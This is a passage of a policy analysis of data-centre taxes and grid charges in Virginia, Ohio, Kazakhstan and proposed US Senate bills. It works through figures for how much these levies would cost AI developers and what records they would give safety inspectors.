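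The state keeps no more than $600 million a year. The commission deducts its costs from anything above that and refunds the rest the following year, in proportion to what each operator paid. Donnellan (2026) calculates in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* that the industry would reach the cap by using about 54.5 terawatt-hours a year, an average load of 6.23 gigawatts. The table shows what happens below and above the cap, ignoring the commission's costs.

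| Average load of all Virginia data centres | Tax before refunds | Amount the state keeps | Effective rate per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gigawatts | $385 million | $385 million | 1.10 cents |
| 6.23 gigawatts | $600 million | $600 million | 1.10 cents |
| 8 gigawatts | $771 million | $600 million | 0.86 cents |
| 12 gigawatts | $1,156 million | $600 million | 0.57 cents |

Above the cap, extra electricity use doesn't raise the total the industry pays. An operator that expands still pays more, because its share of the $600 million grows, and its competitors pay less. At 8 gigawatts, an operator with 1% of the load pays about 0.85 cents for an extra kilowatt-hour. One with 30% of the load pays 0.6 cents, because more of the extra tax is refunded to it. This discount for large operators was probably unintended.

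TaxProf Blog's *Virginia rewrites its AI data center tax bargain* (2026) describes Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use as Pigouvian, since it falls on an industry whose harms are concentrated in one region. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), sees it as a way to balance the budget. The tax is capped and the excess refunded, which states don't usually do with cigarette taxes.

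Greenberg Traurig has the better argument. As Donnellan points out, the tax rate is the same for solar and gas power, in every part of the state and at every hour. A data centre that shut down for the 100 hours a year when the grid is under most strain could save other customers a lot of money, but its operator's tax would fall by only about 1%. The revenue goes into the state's general fund, not to the grid or people living near the data centre.

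The tax is also small compared with the cost of the chips. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a site drawing a steady 500 megawatts would have servers and network equipment costing about $4.4 billion a year. The $48 million tax would add about 1% to that, and slightly less to the site's total yearly cost. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the tax would delay a developer with a fixed budget by about a day.

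### The sales-tax exemption

Virginia kept a tax break that is worth much more to the data-centre industry than the new electricity tax costs it. A company generally qualifies by investing at least $150 million in a data centre and creating 50 well-paid jobs, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). It then pays no sales tax on computers, software, cooling equipment or backup generators, including replacements. The exemption lasts until 2035, and companies that invest enough can extend it to 2050.

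In the 2025 financial year, companies bought $33.2 billion of equipment and software under the exemption and saved about $1.94 billion, an average of 5.8% of the purchase price. Repealing the exemption would therefore have created a levy of roughly 6% on AI chips. On the $30 billion of computing hardware in a one-gigawatt data centre, the sales tax would be $1.75 billion. Spread over the life of the equipment, with interest, this comes to about $420 million a year, compared with about $78 million for the electricity tax on the same site.

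Repeal would have raised more than $1.9 billion over two years, but nearly half of that would have gone to local governments and other funds, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank. The state's general fund would have received just under $1 billion, compared with up to $1.2 billion from the electricity tax. Legislators could therefore expect the electricity tax to raise more for the general fund while costing the industry less.

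The $1.94 billion may also overstate what the exemption costs. Donnellan notes that companies reported the figure themselves and that it varies from year to year with construction. Some of them might have built elsewhere without the exemption. The state's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that each dollar of lost revenue brought back about 48 cents in other state revenue. At that rate, the net cost would be closer to $1 billion a year.

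Most of the benefit goes to a few large companies. Fifty-six companies claimed the exemption in 2025, but The Commonwealth Institute reports that five received 82% of the benefit in 2023. A small developer that can't invest $150 million would usually struggle to qualify on its own.

Other states have gone further than Virginia. Maine has repealed its sales-tax incentive for data centres, and Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs, according to Greenberg Traurig. These decisions may raise the cost of compute by more than Virginia's new tax does, though people rarely call them AI taxes. A Virginia legislative committee must recommend by 15 December 2026 what to do about the state's exemption and whether to raise more money from the industry in other ways.

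### First collections and the state's interest in growth

The tax should have raised about $100 million for July and August but brought in only about $26 million, according to Scott (2026) in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. Kutner (2026) reported in *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* that officials still said they were "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year.

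Low electricity use can't easily explain the shortfall. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million over two months corresponds to an average load of 1.6 gigawatts. But the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, estimated that Virginia's data centres used about 34 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 3.9 gigawatts. Two months of electricity use at that level would have brought in more than $60 million. Late bills or disputes over who owes the tax seem more likely causes. In a building with several tenants, the law puts the tax on whoever holds the utility account, and the contracts determine whether the tenants end up paying.

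The shortfall matters because the state has already decided how to spend the money. The same budget includes $150 million to help people pay for health insurance, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, worries that the state now has a stake in seeing more data centres built. The cap limits that stake, because each extra gigawatt of steady load brings Virginia about $96 million a year from this tax only until the cap is reached.

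Local governments have more to gain. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, near Washington, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centres this year. That is more than twice what the state can keep from the electricity tax. Much of the county's money comes from a yearly property tax on the computers. In recent years the rate has been a little over 4% of assessed value, which starts at half the purchase price and then falls. On $30 billion of hardware, this would average roughly $370 million a year over five years, nearly five times the state's electricity tax.

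Loudoun has nonetheless become the world's largest cluster of data centres. Companies will evidently pay a substantial yearly tax on chips to operate in a place they value, at least if the state waives the sales tax. But they value Loudoun mainly for its network connections and nearby customers. A training run needs neither, so a developer could more easily move it to a county without the tax.

### AEP Ohio's charge for reserved capacity

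A utility that expects a new data centre may have to build power lines and substations years in advance. If the data centre never opens, or uses less power than planned, other customers can end up paying for this infrastructure. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

The following month the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a grid charge for data centres to protect other customers from these costs (PUCO, 2025). It applies to new data centres with loads above 25 megawatts and to existing ones that expand by more than 25 megawatts. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine. The previous minimum was 65%, and the new rules also require more collateral, according to the law firm Vorys.

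Suppose grid capacity costs $5 per kilowatt each month, and a company reserves 500 megawatts but uses only 200. A bill based on use would be $1 million a month. Under the old minimum the company would pay for 325 megawatts, or about $1.6 million, and under the new one for 425 megawatts, or about $2.1 million. The minimum charge gives companies a reason not to reserve capacity they don't need. It is closer to a corrective tax than Virginia's, because the payment depends on what the utility has to build.

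Requests for connections then fell by more than 80%.

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Requests before the charge, from 50 customers | 30,000 megawatts |
| Formal requests for an engineering study, at 36 sites | 13,023 megawatts |
| Signed agreements, February 2026 | 5,642 megawatts |

The first figure comes from E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, and the other two come from New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

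AEP Ohio says the charge filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replies that the utility's figures were inflated from the start, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Both could be right, because requesting a connection cost a developer little, and one planning a single data centre could make requests in several places. The 30,000 megawatts were about three times the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers in recent years. In a separate review of transmission charges, the commission's staff found that the utility had overstated its forecasts by counting some data-centre growth twice, according to Scioto Post's *PUCO Staff Confirms AEP Overstated Load Forecasts*.

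Most of the fall was probably speculative, though the exact share is unknown. About 17,000 megawatts dropped out before any developer had to sign a contract under the new rules, and another 7,400 dropped out between the request for a study and the signature. The second group had taken a formal step, so it is more likely to include real projects that the charge stopped. Some of those may have failed for other reasons, such as a lack of land or money, and some serious developers may have left earlier because they already knew the terms.

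The charge hasn't stopped the industry's growth in Ohio. Including projects under earlier contracts, AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 megawatts to open by 2035, according to the radio station WOWO. If a levy on compute led developers to withdraw mostly plans they would never have carried out, a government that saw planned data centres fall by 80% might wrongly think it had slowed AI.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the charge. They proposed an alternative that would have shifted more of the cost to households, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents those households. But the final rules spare the data centres these companies already had, and a hyperscaler can provide collateral more easily than a start-up can. The manufacturers are challenging the charge before the Ohio Supreme Court.

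Virginia will soon have a similar charge in addition to its tax. From January 2027, large customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and at least 60% of the generation capacity, according to the American Action Forum's *Virginia’s New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. A customer with a 500-megawatt contract would pay for at least 425 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 300 megawatts of generation.

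### Kazakhstan's levy on cryptocurrency miners

Kazakhstan taxed computing by the kilowatt-hour more than four years before Virginia did. In 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve puzzles and earn new coins. Many miners moved across the border to use Kazakhstan's cheap coal power. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's Bitcoin computing power by that August.

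Kazakhstan charged cryptocurrency miners a levy of 1 tenge (about 0.23 US cents) per kilowatt-hour from January 2022, a fifth of Virginia's rate. The levy raised only about $1.5 million in the first quarter, which corresponds to an average load of roughly 300 megawatts. A few months earlier, officials had estimated that registered miners used about 600 megawatts and unregistered ones twice as much.

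Kazakhstan's miners were using less electricity by then mainly because they couldn't get it. After shortages in the autumn, the grid operator cut off their supply in late January, and in the spring the authorities closed more than 100 illegal sites. The country's share of Bitcoin computing had already fallen to 13% in January, too early for the levy to have had much effect. The price of Bitcoin also fell by more than half in 2022, which would have driven out some miners anyway.

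In July 2022 Kazakhstan replaced its flat rate with one that ranged from 1 to 10 tenge and was highest for miners who paid least for electricity. The top rate was about 2 US cents, nearly twice Virginia's. A law passed in 2023 then required miners to hold licences and restricted how much electricity they could buy from the national grid. Kazakhstan added licensing to its levy because miners can evade a levy by hiding, and a levy can't guarantee that there is enough electricity for everyone else.

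The licence was much easier to administer than one for frontier models would be. Officials had to know who was mining and where the power came from, but they didn't have to judge what the computers produced. Bitcoin machines are also easy to identify, because they do almost nothing except mine.

Tax rates for cryptocurrency mining don't transfer well to AI either. Electricity is usually a miner's largest running cost, so a tax of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour can turn a profit into a loss. The same tax would add less than 2% to an AI data centre's yearly costs, because power is a small part of them.

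### Water prices and cooling rules

A water charge has even less effect on the cost of AI. Fairfax Water, which supplies much of northern Virginia, has charged around $4 per 1,000 gallons in recent years. In 2021 Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 355 million gallons, more than a quarter of the city's water. At Fairfax's price, that would cost about $1.4 million.

An Nvidia H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, so it uses about 100 million kilowatt-hours. American data centres used about a tenth of a gallon of water on site per kilowatt-hour in 2023, although those that cool by evaporation can use five times as much.

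| Charge on a run of 10^26 FLOP | Amount | Share of the $140 million computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Water at $4 per 1,000 gallons, average use | $40,000 | 0.03% |
| Water at $4 per 1,000 gallons, heavy evaporation | $200,000 | 0.14% |
| Water at $40 per 1,000 gallons, average use | $400,000 | 0.3% |
| Virginia's electricity tax | $1.1 million | 0.8% |

Even a tenfold rise in the price of water would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to train a model. It might affect the choice of cooling system, but a modest rise wouldn't. If a data centre could stop evaporating half a gallon per kilowatt-hour by using 10% more electricity, the extra power would cost 0.94 cents per kilowatt-hour, at a price of 9.4 cents including Virginia's tax. The water saved would cost only 0.2 cents. The company would keep evaporating water until the price reached about $19 per 1,000 gallons. Because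 Virginia taxes electricity but not water, its tax slightly increases the incentive to use evaporative cooling.

Virginia's new standards avoid this problem by regulating which cooling systems companies use. By July 2027, the state's environmental agency must set criteria for identifying places where evaporative cooling could leave others without enough water, or without enough good-quality water. Data centres in those places will have to use, as far as practicable, air cooling, closed loops (which recirculate the same water) or a more efficient system.

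The rules are stricter in the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area. New data centres there will have to use air cooling, closed loops, or only recycled water and stormwater. Greenberg Traurig reports that this applies to centres that complete an air permit application after 1 January 2027, while News From The States gives the starting date as July 2027. Senator Glen Sturtevant, a Republican, objected that some parts of the state would get weaker protection or none.

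It makes some sense to vary water rules by location, because a gallon matters more where wells are running low. A regulator can also check whether a building uses closed-loop cooling without knowing much about AI. A direct rule therefore works better than a levy for cooling, but it works because inspectors agree on what to look for, and examiners of a model's alignment do not.

### What electricity and water meters can show

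Before the tax passed, Delegate David Reid, whose Loudoun district has more data centres than any other, wondered whether a power tax could apply to them without also applying to other heavy users such as a shipyard, according to Cardinal News. The final law makes this distinction by defining a data centre as a facility whose main service is to store, manage and process data, with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling. The definition excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications.

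Greenberg Traurig infers from that exception that legislators were mainly targeting AI. But the law never mentions AI, and its definition also covers data centres that process bank payments or store family photographs. A large cloud site may do all of these. To tax only AI, officials would need to know what each customer was running, and Faivre and Cen note that even then the line between AI and other computing is unclear. An ordinary search engine, for example, can produce data that a company later uses to train a model.

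Separating training from use might be a little easier. A large training run can draw heavy power day and night for weeks, while customer requests usually rise and fall with the time of day. Hourly readings could help inspectors tell the two apart, though a company could hide the pattern by running other jobs at the same time. Virginia's tax is based on the monthly total, so it doesn't distinguish between them. AEP Ohio's charge is even less informative about how the machines are used, because it depends largely on the capacity a customer reserves.

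Like other flat levies, neither charge varies with how dangerous a model is. Someone who uses a few chips to adapt a downloaded model for cyberattacks could stay far below Virginia's one-megawatt minimum and Ohio's 25-megawatt minimum. Water use is a particularly poor guide to danger, since a new AI site with closed-loop cooling may use less water than an old building full of web servers.

Records of data centres' electricity and water use could be more useful for safety than the charges. The Virginia General Assembly has ordered state agencies to collect information each year on data centres' contracted electricity, water use and generators. Legislators will receive only combined totals, but an inspector looking for an undeclared training run would want the figures for each site and the name of whoever was renting the machines.

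## The US Senate proposals to tax data centres

Two Senate Democrats proposed federal taxes on data centres in the summer of 2026. Ron Wyden of Oregon wants a new tax on what data centres earn, to raise money for nearby communities and for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Mark Warner of Virginia would deny a valuable tax deduction to many data centres that run AI, in a bill that mostly concerns electricity and water. Neither tax is meant to make models safer, but both senators had to settle details that supporters of levies often leave vague, such as who owes the tax and how to count the income of a data centre that a company uses itself.

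### Wyden's white paper

Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law. On 6 August the committee's Democratic staff published a white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. Its first part would end several tax breaks for new data centres. The best known is 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full price of equipment in the year it starts using it, instead of over several years. New data centres would also lose tax benefits for investing in poor areas and for paying rent to property investment trusts.

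The staff argue that hyperscalers spending roughly $700 billion this year don't need encouragement. Ramzanali adds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The property industry objects to calling the plan a removal of incentives. The Real Estate Roundtable argues in its *Roundtable Weekly* that most of these rules apply to many kinds of investment, so excluding data centres would be a "discriminatory" penalty. That is a fair description of the change to bonus depreciation, which other industries would keep.

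The second part is a new tax on gross receipts, meaning all the money a data centre takes in before subtracting costs. The staff propose a "low single-digit rate" but give no exact figure.

### Who would owe the tax

The staff start from the definition of a data centre in federal law, which is roughly a facility that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing and sending digital information. That definition alone would cover an ordinary company's server room, so they would exempt small IT departments, internet infrastructure and small local data-centre operators.

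Each exemption needs further definitions. A hospital's server room would be exempt if it was small, belonged to the hospital and served its employees, and if the hospital didn't sell AI or cloud services. If the hospital licensed its scan-reading model to other hospitals, it could lose the exemption even though its machines did much the same work. A small local operator would lose its exemption by selling to a hyperscaler. The staff don't say whether renting out one spare rack for a month would count.

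It can also be hard to say who runs a data centre. A property company may own the building and maintain the cooling, while a cloud company installs the chips and rents computing time to Microsoft, which resells it to an AI developer. The staff would tax the "data center operator", generally the company that maintains the facility and can sell its services. Here the property company does part of the maintenance, but the cloud company sells the services. If both had to pay, or Microsoft paid again when it resold the time, the tax would compound in the way economists dislike.

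Assets from before 2024 would reduce the bill, because the staff date the current building boom to the end of 2023. In their example, a data centre with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax. The calculation uses the original purchase price, which could give a company a reason to keep obsolete servers on its books. The largest companies wouldn't get this relief, so the plan is less favourable to incumbents than the data tax from the 2023 hackathon, which charged nothing for models companies had already trained.

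### The deemed minimum

A tax on data-centre receipts would miss companies that use their own data centres. If Google trains and runs its Gemini models in its own data centre, customers pay for Gemini and nobody pays the data centre, so it has no receipts to tax. A company that rents the same chips would pay the tax indirectly, through its supplier's prices.

The staff would close the loophole by estimating what the data centre ought to have earned. Officials would add up a year's running expenses, part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The company would owe tax on this "deemed minimum" or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

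The staff suggest applying the rule to any company whose data-centre assets cost more than $25 billion. It would also cover a data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. OpenAI, with a compute budget of $50 billion, would be such a customer. A company that finances or guarantees a data centre could also fall under the rule if the arrangement gave it something close to control.

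The table gives a worked example for a one-gigawatt site whose owner uses it entirely for its own AI. The construction costs and electricity bill come from Epoch AI. The lifetimes, the other expenses, the 15% markup and the 3% rate are assumptions, since the white paper gives none of them.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware, $30 billion over 5 years | $6.0 billion |
| Everything else built, $14 billion over 20 years | $0.7 billion |
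| Electricity | $0.6 billion |
| Wages and other expenses | $0.3 billion |
| Total cost | $7.6 billion |
| Deemed receipts, with a 15% markup | $8.7 billion |
| Tax at 3% | $262 million |

If the owner rented half the site to outsiders for $5 billion, it would still owe $262 million, because the deemed minimum would exceed the actual receipts. If it rented out the whole site for $12 billion, it would owe $360 million.

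The size of the tax depends heavily on how long officials think a chip lasts. If they spread the hardware's cost over three years, the tax rises to about $400 million, and over seven years it falls to about $203 million. Doubling the markup to 30% matters much less, raising the tax to $296 million. Engineers and investors already disagree about how long AI chips last, and under this rule a tax court might have to decide.

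A $25 billion threshold would also create a cliff. A company with a 500-megawatt site worth $22 billion, used only for its own AI service, could owe nothing. If it added 100 megawatts for $4.4 billion, it would owe about $157 million a year on the whole site.

The deemed minimum is the most important part of the plan for safety, because it covers models that a company trains in its own data centres. But it is too small to slow anyone much. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a 3% rise in the cost of compute delays a developer with a fixed budget by about three days.

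### The October draft

The staff promised draft legislation for the autumn, and Wyden released it on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). He also released a separate draft bill to expand unemployment insurance and support displaced workers while they retrain. Wyden had added research and development credits to the tax breaks that data centres would lose. In its comments on the white paper, the consumer group Public Citizen had asked the committee to consider this change.

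Republican support looks thin. *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* (Leddy) quotes Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC as "not hearing anything" from congressional Republicans about new AI taxes. One exception is Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who wants a federal tax equal to 100% of any state or local tax incentive a data centre gets, according to *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (Bramwell, 2026).

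Moreno's proposal could cost the industry more than Wyden's new tax. Virginia's sales-tax exemption is worth about $420 million a year to a one-gigawatt site, and Moreno's tax would take all of it. States would also have no reason to compete through tax breaks, because the federal government would collect whatever they gave away.

ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress in November. From January, they could try to pass a data-centre tax by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. President Trump could veto it, and he has been urging communities to welcome data centres.

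### Warner's bill and the green certificate

Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) on 21 July, in the same package as the Secure AI Act. S. 5054 would end bonus depreciation for equipment in "AI data centers". Companies would still deduct the full cost, but later.

A company that buys $30 billion of servers can deduct their cost with or without bonus depreciation, which saves it $6.3 billion in federal tax at the 21% corporate rate. With bonus depreciation, it gets the whole saving in the first year, while the normal schedule for computers spreads it over six tax years. At an interest rate of 8%, waiting costs the company about $780 million, as much as a one-off tax of 2.6% on the servers. A company with no taxable profit, such as OpenAI, gains little from early deductions, so losing them would have little direct effect on it.

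The bill defines an AI data centre as one that contains at least one graphics processing unit and is at least 20% devoted to developing or running AI, but it doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of. Suppose a hall has 100 racks, of which ten run AI and draw 130 kilowatts each, while the other 90 draw ten kilowatts each. AI takes up 10% of the racks but 59% of the power, so the hall would meet the 20% threshold if it were measured by power but not if it were measured by racks.

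The bill defines a graphics processing unit as a circuit designed to speed up image rendering, graphics processing and parallel computation. Google's TPUs don't render images, so Google could argue that a data centre full of them contains no graphics processing units and therefore isn't an AI data centre. A rival using Nvidia chips for the same work would lose the deduction.

Under Warner's bill, an AI data centre would keep the deduction if it had Gold or Platinum certification under LEED, the green-building rating system of the U.S. Green Building Council, a private organisation. Federal energy and environment officials could jointly accept another standard if it was at least as strict. The tax would therefore depend on a certifier's judgement, which levies were supposed to avoid. The bill also refers to the most recent version of LEED, so the council could change who pays by revising its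 rules.

A green certificate is much easier to issue than one for alignment, but it has some of the same effects on competition. If meeting the standard cost $1 million whatever the size of the building, the owner of a one-gigawatt site would pay that to save $780 million, while the owner of a one-megawatt site would save only about $780,000 and might not seek certification. The certificate also gives officials no information about the models inside, so a developer could train a dangerous model in a Platinum building and keep the full deduction.

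The disclosure rules may be more useful for safety than the tax. Operators of data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more would have to report their monthly electricity use, peak demand and long-term power contracts. For new sites, they would have to file estimates 180 days before opening. Federal officials would publish the reports, with exemptions for national security, and could check them with utilities. Confidentiality agreements couldn't prevent the required disclosures, and a company that knowingly filed a false report could be fined up to $100,000 a day.

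These reports would cover each site separately, unlike the combined totals that Virginia's legislators will receive, but they wouldn't name the customers using the chips. A substantial training run could also go undetected at a site under the 25-megawatt limit. Such a site could run about 18,000 Nvidia H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in a little over five months.

### The Tax Foundation's critique

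The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours taxes with few special rules, criticises both plans. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson complain that Warner doesn't explain how to measure the 20% and that Wyden's staff don't define "internet infrastructure" or a "small" operator. They also worry that the white paper's language about complex financial arrangements could cover almost anyone who helps pay for a data centre.

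By one estimate, Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. It would bring in $6.9 billion in the first year but lose money from 2034 onwards, when companies claimed the deductions the bill had made them postpone. A government that wanted a permanent fund for AI inspectors would therefore need another source of money.

The estimate is very uncertain, and the bill's definitions are largely to blame.

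| Scenario | Share of data centres with the green certificate | Share passing the 20% AI test | Revenue over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 35% | $17.5 billion |
| Central | 10% | 50% | $29.9 billion |
| High | 0% | 70% | about $46.5 billion |

All three scenarios imply the same starting pool of about $144 billion in investment in 2027. They differ because of guesses about how many companies will get the certificate and how many sites will count as AI data centres. The low scenario may still be too high, since the operators of more than a quarter of large sites should want a certificate worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

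Lautz and colleagues object to Wyden's tax mainly because it does not depend on profit. A 4% tax on receipts takes 40% of a company's profit if its margin is 10%, and 200% if its margin is 2%. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, applies a 3% rate to a model data centre that cost $1 billion to build and has revenue of $220 million and a pre-tax profit of $33 million. The new tax would be $6.6 million, or a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes take 80% of the profit, the new tax would bring the total to 100%.

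These figures assume that operators can't raise their prices. If they charged customers about 3.1% more and lost no business, their profits would stay the same and the customers would pay the tax. Operators would probably pass on only part of the tax, because exempt and foreign competitors would limit how far prices could rise.

Michel also thinks a tax on revenue would hit less profitable operators hardest, while Wyden's staff expect hyperscalers to bear most of it. Both could be right, since hyperscalers would pay the most in total and low-margin cloud companies would lose a larger share of their profit. The companies most at risk are those too big for the small-operator exemption but less profitable than Amazon or Google.

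The Foundation and Michel prefer ordinary taxes on profits and capital gains, which would collect more if AI succeeded. These taxes are a reasonable way to raise revenue, but they wouldn't restrain a company that was spending heavily on a dangerous model and hadn't yet made a profit.

### How simple the tax could be

A levy like Wyden's would need many experts. Officials would have to estimate the life of a chip, choose a fair markup and work out which of several companies runs a building. The white paper compares the deemed minimum to transfer pricing, the rules for what one part of a company should charge another. Disputes over those rules can involve huge sums. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the Internal Revenue Service was seeking another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, mainly because of how the company had divided its profits among countries.

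These experts would be accountants and valuers, who, unlike examiners of alignment, have established methods and courts to settle their disputes. Levies therefore still need experts, but nobody collecting these two taxes would have to judge a model, because neither tax is designed to charge more for dangerous models.

A levy can be much simpler if its base is easier to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* in August, days after Wyden's white paper. Leddy reports that it would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of data-centre electricity, close to Virginia's rate. The one-gigawatt site in the example would pay about $71 million a year, and nobody would need to estimate its receipts.

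At 3.7 cents, the electricity tax would raise as much from that site as Wyden's tax does in the example. A company with older, less efficient chips would pay more for the same computing, which might favour rivals that can afford new ones. But the tax would avoid the need for most of the difficult definitions.

The Wyden plan is complex partly because it tries to charge the companies behind the boom while sparing everyone else. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that politicians have chosen a tax before deciding what they want to achieve. Exempting small operators makes sense if the aim is to make rich companies pay for retraining workers, but less sense if the aim is safety, because small sites can be dangerous too.

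### Moving data centres abroad

Wyden's staff plan to tax data centres in orbit, but they say that foreign data centres serving Americans need "further consideration". If the owner of an orbital data centre claimed that it was outside the United States, American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. Blue Origin and SpaceX have proposed building millions of orbital data centres, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026).

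Lautz and colleagues warn that both Senate proposals could push investment overseas, but they don't estimate how much. Evidence from within the United States suggests that new data centres are quite mobile. Companies began building in Virginia after it introduced its tax exemption nearly two decades ago, according to PBS News' *Virginia has a data center boon* (2026). The state's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

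Taxes are only one attraction, though. Oregon also offers reliable hydropower and a cool climate, according to OPB's *Oregon Legislature passes 'POWER Act,' targeting industrial energy users like data centers* (2025). By Michel's figures, the model data centre would pay about $7.9 million in taxes in Charlotte, North Carolina, and $26.4 million in Santa Clara County. The gap is nearly three times what Wyden's tax would add at 3%, yet Santa Clara has a large cluster of data centres because companies want to be in Silicon Valley.

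Leaving the country is a bigger step than choosing another state, since a company may face export controls on its chips and a less predictable government. A tax of a few per cent probably wouldn't drive many data centres abroad by itself, but one high enough to slow AI development could. Hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a new site and needs replacing every few years, so a developer could install the next generation of chips abroad.

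Training abroad would be hard to tax. A developer could train a model in its own data centre in the Gulf, send it back to the US and run it for customers in Texas. Extending the withholding tax for orbital data centres to foreign ones wouldn't catch this, because there would be no payment to withhold tax from. The government would need a deemed minimum for foreign sites too, and foreign records to calculate it.

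Trump made a blunter proposal on 20 November, threatening to block American companies from building data centres abroad or charge them a "tremendous tax". He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. He said he was worried that China would take the data centres (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Congress has the power to tax, and Trump didn't say whether he would ask for its approval.

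A tax on building abroad would apply to the developer in the Gulf. It would only have to match the tax at home to remove the advantage of leaving, and a much higher one could do a lot of damage. Bragg's colleague Ina Fried points out that American companies often need foreign sites to respond quickly to customers there, or to obey laws that require data to stay in a country. The tax would not apply to a developer that rented chips abroad from a foreign company instead of building its own site.
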